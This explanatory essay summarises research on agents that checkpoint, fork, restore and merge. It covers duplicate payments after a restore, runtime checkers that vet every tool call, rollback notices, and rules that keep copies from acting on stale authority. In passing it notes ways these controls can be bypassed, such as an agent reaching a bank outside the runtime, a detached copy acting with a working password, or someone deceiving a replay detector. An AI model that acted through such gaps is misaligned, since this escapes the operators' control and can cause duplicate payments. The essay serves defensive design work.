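*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent reserves the budget and saves a checkpoint. The school then approves one purchase, and the agent chooses supplier R and authorises payment. Later, the agent restores the checkpoint to see whether supplier L would be better. The restored state contains neither the approval nor the payment. If the software relies on that state, the agent may ask the school to approve the same purchase again, or it may pay L as well as R.

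The restored state correctly describes an earlier moment, but the restore doesn't change the outside records of the school's decision and the payment. The agent's stored knowledge is therefore out of date as soon as the restore finishes, and the agent can't tell this from that knowledge alone. If it starts the purchase again, it makes a splitting error by treating a half-finished task as a new one.

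Zheng and colleagues' solution is a separate record that the agent can't alter. Trusted software, called the runtime, sits between the agent and its tools. It checks every tool call against this record instead of relying on the agent's account of what has happened. The record has to hold four kinds of information:

- The structure of the task and the results it still requires. The purchase can end with L or R, and payment must come before shipment.
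- Which calls refer to the same action. The approval step in the restored branch refers to the approval that the school has already given.
- What the runtime has already authorised, and how far each call has progressed. This includes the payment to R.
- Which version of the rules is in force, so that the runtime can deal with a call that arrives while the rules are changing.

They proved that an exact checker needs all four kinds of information. For each kind, they constructed two records that look identical without it but require different answers. Suppose the school's policy allows one approval, and a restored branch contains the call "approve purchase". If the call refers to the existing approval, the agent can continue. If it refers to a second purchase, it needs a second approval, which the policy forbids. The call is worded the same way in both cases, so the checker can distinguish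 them only by the recorded link between call and action.

### How the checker decides

When the agent asks to fork, restore or merge, the runtime checks the request before it takes effect:

1. It works out from the record what the task would look like afterwards and which results the task must still be able to reach.
2. It marks each remaining call as either a new authorisation or a reuse of an earlier one. A reused call gets the stored result and adds nothing to the list of authorised actions.
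3. It lists every order in which the calls could finish the task without breaking the policy, given what it has already authorised.
4. It removes any order that would at some point leave a required result with no permitted way to finish. It repeats this step until there is nothing more to remove.

If any orders remain, the checker returns "Accepted", and those orders become the rules for the agent's next calls. If none remain, it returns "Reject" with a list of the removals and their reasons, which other software can verify. It returns "Invalid" if the request is faulty, for example if it names a checkpoint that doesn't exist.

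The table applies these steps to the laptop.

| Request | Already authorised | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fork into a branch for L and a branch for R | Budget, approval | Accepted |
| The same fork, when the policy forbids buying from R | Budget, approval | Reject |
| Restore a branch that must still be able to buy from L | Budget, approval, payment to R | Reject |
| Merge and drop R without the school's permission | Budget, approval | Invalid |

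In the third row, the only way to buy from L is to authorise a second payment, which the policy forbids. In the fourth, every remaining call might obey the purchasing rules, but the agent would have ruled out an outcome the school still requires. Reducing the set of possible actions can therefore make the agent less safe.

Step 4 is needed because two plans that are each safe alone can have no safe way to run together. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a software release that must support two plans. The normal plan is to get approval and then deploy, and the emergency plan is to deploy and then file a report. The policy permits both orders but forbids deploying first and getting approval afterwards.

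If the agent deploys first, the normal plan can finish only in the forbidden order, so the checker removes the emergency order. The emergency plan now has no permitted way to finish, so the checker removes the normal order too. Nothing remains, so the checker answers "Reject". A checker that looked at each plan separately would have accepted both.

An answer applies only to the record that the checker examined. If the agent makes another tool call before an accepted request takes effect, the runtime discards the answer and checks again. The new rules replace the old ones in a single step, so each call falls entirely under one set of rules, even if the machine crashes partway through.

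### Proofs and tests

The main theorem is that the checker accepts a request exactly when there is a safe way to carry it out. When it accepts, the rules it produces allow every order of calls that can safely coexist. The guarantee holds through later calls, forks, restores, merges and restarts.

Zheng and colleagues verified the core of this argument in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The Lean proofs cover a simplified finite version of the checker, two forms each of fork, restore and merge, and the case where a tool call coincides with a change of rules. Conventional proofs cover the more general version of the checker. They also show that all four kinds of information are necessary and that the runtime matches an ideal machine that makes each change in one step.

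The tests are much narrower. The researchers ran 19 tests of the checker's code on small constructed cases, and all passed. The checker took at most 53 milliseconds to accept a task with up to 128 possible results. The time can grow quickly when calls may happen in any order, because the checker lists the orders one by one. The largest such case had 720 orders, the number possible with six calls, while ten calls would have more than 3.6 million. The paper reports no trial with a live agent, a real supplier or a bank.

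The proofs also depend on assumptions that a deployed system could break. Every tool call must go through the runtime, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that can reach the bank another way. Someone must also correctly register which calls refer to the same action. If a developer registers two separate purchases as one, the runtime will reuse the first approval for the second, and the proof won't reveal the mistake.

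### Replay or a new branch

A system without such a registry has to judge whether a call after a restore repeats an earlier action or starts a different one. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why request IDs, which online services often use to catch repeated requests, fail for language-model agents. If a bank receives the same payment request twice with the same ID, it returns the first result instead of paying again. This works for an ordinary program, which sends an identical request after a restart. But a language model rewrites the request and may give it a new ID, in which case the bank treats it as a second payment.

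In a test with simulated services, the agent made a duplicate transaction in all ten trials that included a restore and in none of the ten that didn't. A restore can also bring back a single-use permission that the agent has already used. In the test, a service that checked only whether the permission was genuine accepted it again, while one that kept a list of used permissions refused it. The experiment was small and used one model, but users and developers had reported problems with repeated or stale tool actions in all 12 agent frameworks surveyed.

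ACRFence is their proposed remedy. It would keep a log of every tool call that can't be undone. When a restored agent makes a new call, a small language model would compare it with the log. It would ignore details that normally change between attempts, such as request IDs and times, and look at those that express the purpose, such as the amount and the recipient. There are then two main outcomes:

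- If the new call has the same purpose as the old one, ACRFence returns the recorded result without carrying out the action again. This is a replay.
- If the purpose differs, for example because the recipient has changed, ACRFence blocks the call, shows the agent the earlier one, and requires it to open a new branch explicitly.

ACRFence also warns the agent before it tries to reuse a permission that it has already spent.

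The choice between replay and a new branch carries the same two risks as the choice between revising a memory and starting a new context. If a user wants to send the same person $500 twice and ACRFence matches the second payment with the first, it returns the old receipt and the second payment never happens, which is a merging error. If ACRFence mistakes a repeat of one payment for a different payment and the agent opens a new branch, the user pays twice, which is a splitting error. Opening a new branch doesn't cancel the first payment, so the agent still has to account for it.

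The researchers tested the failure but had not built ACRFence, so nobody knows how often its language model would choose wrongly. They acknowledge that someone could also try to deceive the model. The registry in the laptop example avoids relying on a model's judgement by fixing the link between calls and actions in advance, but developers must describe the task's actions before the agent can take them.

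Agents can repeat actions even without a language model changing its wording. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five agent frameworks with fixed scripts and no language model. CrewAI repeated completed work after a restore, despite a documented guarantee that it wouldn't. LangGraph repeated completed work after a real crash but not after a planned pause. No two frameworks followed the same rules, so a developer who moves a payment agent from one to another can't assume it will resume in the same way.

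Khan also found that when several processes resume the same paused task at once in LangGraph, one human approval can trigger the action several times, usually once per process. The action also repeated in all ten trials with two processes on separate machines, but not when the processes resumed one after another. Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in a shared store before doing anything else, and only one claim can succeed.

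Counting actions wouldn't catch every fault of this kind. If a system uses one approval twice but returns a stored result the second time, the school pays only once, but the list of approvals is still wrong. These results apply to particular software versions and the operations Khan tested, and they don't show how often such faults occur in practice.

### Planarian's rollback

After an ordinary restore, the agent forgets an action whose effects remain. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns the agent's files, running programs and supported online services to an earlier state but leaves the agent's conversation as it was, so the agent remembers an action whose effects have been undone.

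Suppose the agent changes the school's remaining budget in a database from $1,000 to $400 and writes a report about it. After a rollback, the database shows $1,000 again and the report is gone, while the conversation still contains the message that the update succeeded. That message correctly records what happened, but an agent that assumes it still describes the database will use the wrong budget.

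Planarian therefore ends the conversation history with a notice that a rollback has taken place, a description of the restored state, and a summary of earlier attempts from that point. Guo and colleagues keep the older messages because the messages contain evidence about which approaches failed. The agent has to update its view of the current state while keeping what it learned from the attempts that Planarian rolled back.

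To reverse changes in a database, Planarian saves the old values before each change and records which rows the change affected. On a rollback, it undoes the changes in reverse order. If the agent first lowered the budget from $1,000 to $400 and then to $250, undoing the second change restores $400 and undoing the first restores $1,000. Undoing the first change before the second would leave the budget at $400.

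Planarian runs only actions that it knows how to undo and rejects other requests. The prototype supports only SQL databases, which store data in tables, and assumes that nobody else is changing the agent's part of the database. When Planarian forks an agent, it prevents the copy from using any service that doesn't offer separate branches, because undoing one agent's changes could damage the other's work.

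Planarian's results show that rollback can be useful as well as safe. An agent that could return to an earlier state after a failure scored 15 times as much as an ordinary agent in a Mario game, and 1.4 times as much in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. A version that saved states but never returned to them also beat the ordinary agent, though by less, so some of the gain may come from how saving affects the games' timing. In separate tests that replayed recorded tool calls, Planarian increased completion time by 1% to 3%.

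None of these comparisons included an agent that rolled back without receiving the notice, so they can't show how much the notice helped or how often an agent without it would have mistaken its old messages for current facts.

### What a copy inherits

A copy starts with all of the original's stored knowledge, but copying affects some of it more than the rest. The table sorts this knowledge by how copying affects it, using a copy of the laptop agent as the example.

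| Inherited knowledge | Example | What the copy should do |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | How to compare two laptops' specifications | Keep using them |
| The state of the world | L's price, R's stock, the remaining budget | Check before relying on them |
| Its own permissions, commitments and past actions | "I have approval to buy one laptop" | Treat them as possibly false until an outside record confirms them |

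General facts usually remain true, although they can also become outdated after a model's knowledge cutoff. For facts about the state of the world, a date on each record helps the copy decide which to check first. If the copy starts a minute after the checkpoint, most of these facts will still be correct.

Copying an agent can make even recent statements about it false. The school approved one laptop purchase by one agent. After a fork, two agents have the record "I have approval", and if both act on it, the school gets two laptops. If the original promised to answer R by Friday, both agents may reply, or each may leave it to the other. A record of a past action can be true of the original and false of the copy, while a restored agent may have no record of something it did. In each case, the agent needs to know that someone has copied or restored it, and its inherited memories can't contain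 that information.

Before it acts, a copy needs to know whether it replaces the original, works alongside it, or has become a separate agent. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes these cases. If an agent moves to a new server, the old version must stop acting. If two versions run at once, they need a rule for sharing authority. An independent copy needs a new identity and its own private records. The agent's identifier can't show which case applies, because copying the agent's files gives both versions the same one.

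One solution is to attach a number to the agent's authority and raise it at each handover. Suppose the original has number 7 and its replacement gets number 8. If the original reconnects a week later, services that check the number will reject its requests because they are marked 7. Another is a lease, which gives one version authority for a limited time and has to be renewed.

Zhao and Zhao also require the agent to settle uncertain actions before it resumes. If a connection failed during a payment, the agent should ask the bank whether the payment went through, or repeat the request if the bank can recognise a repeat. If neither is possible, it should stop. These rules work only if copies and services follow them. A detached copy with a working password could still act, so the operator would have to cancel the password or have the service enforce the limit. Zhao and Zhao tested moving an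 agent between models and machines under supervision, and they don't claim that every outside action will happen exactly once.

An operator can't tell from a copy's memories alone whether it is an authorised successor. In *The Cognitive Continuity Test*, He and Yu (2026) give the example of two requests to install exactly the same agent state as a successor, one from someone authorised to do so and one from someone who isn't. A test that examines only the state can't distinguish the two requests, because they differ only in who made them.

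He and Yu attach a continuity record to each proposed change in an agent's stored state. The record identifies who authorised the change, what evidence supports it, what changed, and the previous state. A program checks the record and returns one of three verdicts. "Valid" means every required check passed. "Invalid" means the program found a contradiction, such as a signature from someone without authority. "Indeterminate" means it found no contradiction but some evidence is missing, so the operator can look for the missing evidence and run the check again. The third verdict is useful for a restored agent, whose records may be incomplete without any wrongdoing.

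The checking program gave the expected verdict in all 576 test cases. A simple comparison of the old and new states accepted 60% of the changes it should have rejected. But He and Yu generated the cases to fit their own rules, and they haven't tested the method on an agent that actually moved to another model. A valid record also doesn't prove that the agent's memories are true, because an authorised person can sign a false statement.

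### Merging what the copies learned

Copies of an agent can learn different things, and combining their knowledge afterwards creates a further risk of error. Suppose an agent has tried a supplier's order form ten times and succeeded eight times. An operator then makes two copies of the agent, and each copy tries the form five more times.

| Attempts | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
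| The original's, before copying | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| New attempts by copy A | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| New attempts by copy B | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| All distinct attempts | 9 | 11 | 45% |
| Copy A's whole store | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| Copy B's whole store | 8 | 7 | 53% |
| The two stores added together | 17 | 13 | 57% |

The correct total is 9 successes in 20 attempts, or 45%. Both stores include the original's ten attempts, so adding the stores together counts those attempts twice and gives 17 in 30, or 57%. The double counting also makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because it appears to be based on 30 attempts instead of 20.

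More copies make the error worse. With ten copies that had the same average results, counting each attempt once would give 13 successes in 60, or 22%. Adding the ten stores together would still give 57%, because each store includes the old successes, so the new evidence could never outweigh the old however many copies the operator made.

Double counting can also hide a change in the world. The copies succeeded in one of their ten new attempts, compared with eight of the ten earlier attempts they share. If every success rate is equally likely at first, as in the route example, these results favour two different rates over one by about 65 to 1. The supplier has probably changed its form, and the agent should give the old attempts less weight or none. But someone who compares only the two stores' totals will see similar success rates, 60% and 53%, mainly because both totals include the same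 ten old attempts.

Provenance, a record of where each piece of knowledge came from, prevents the double counting. The agent gives each attempt a permanent identifier when it happens, and copies keep the identifiers of the attempts they inherit. When the stores merge, the system keeps one record for each identifier before counting successes and failures. A similar rule from He and Yu requires the stated number of sessions an agent has had with other people to equal the number of distinct session records. The rule is meant to stop an agent from inflating its history, but it would also reject a total of 30 backed by only 20 records.

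The identifiers have to differ between copies. If both copies continued numbering from 11 to 15, the system would treat copy B's five new attempts as duplicates of copy A's and discard five real results. Including the copy's name in each identifier avoids this.

A system that keeps only totals can merge them correctly if it saved the totals when it was copied. It adds the two stores and subtracts the saved totals once, which gives 17 − 8 = 9 successes and 30 − 10 = 20 attempts. Written lessons are harder to combine because they have no counts to subtract. If both copies inherited the lesson that the order form usually works, a language model that merges their notes may treat it as two independent confirmations. To avoid this mistake, the system needs to link each lesson to the attempts that support it.

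Two copies with separate identifiers can still rely on the same evidence. If both read the same mistaken email about the supplier, their two records are only one piece of evidence, so the system also has to store each record's source.
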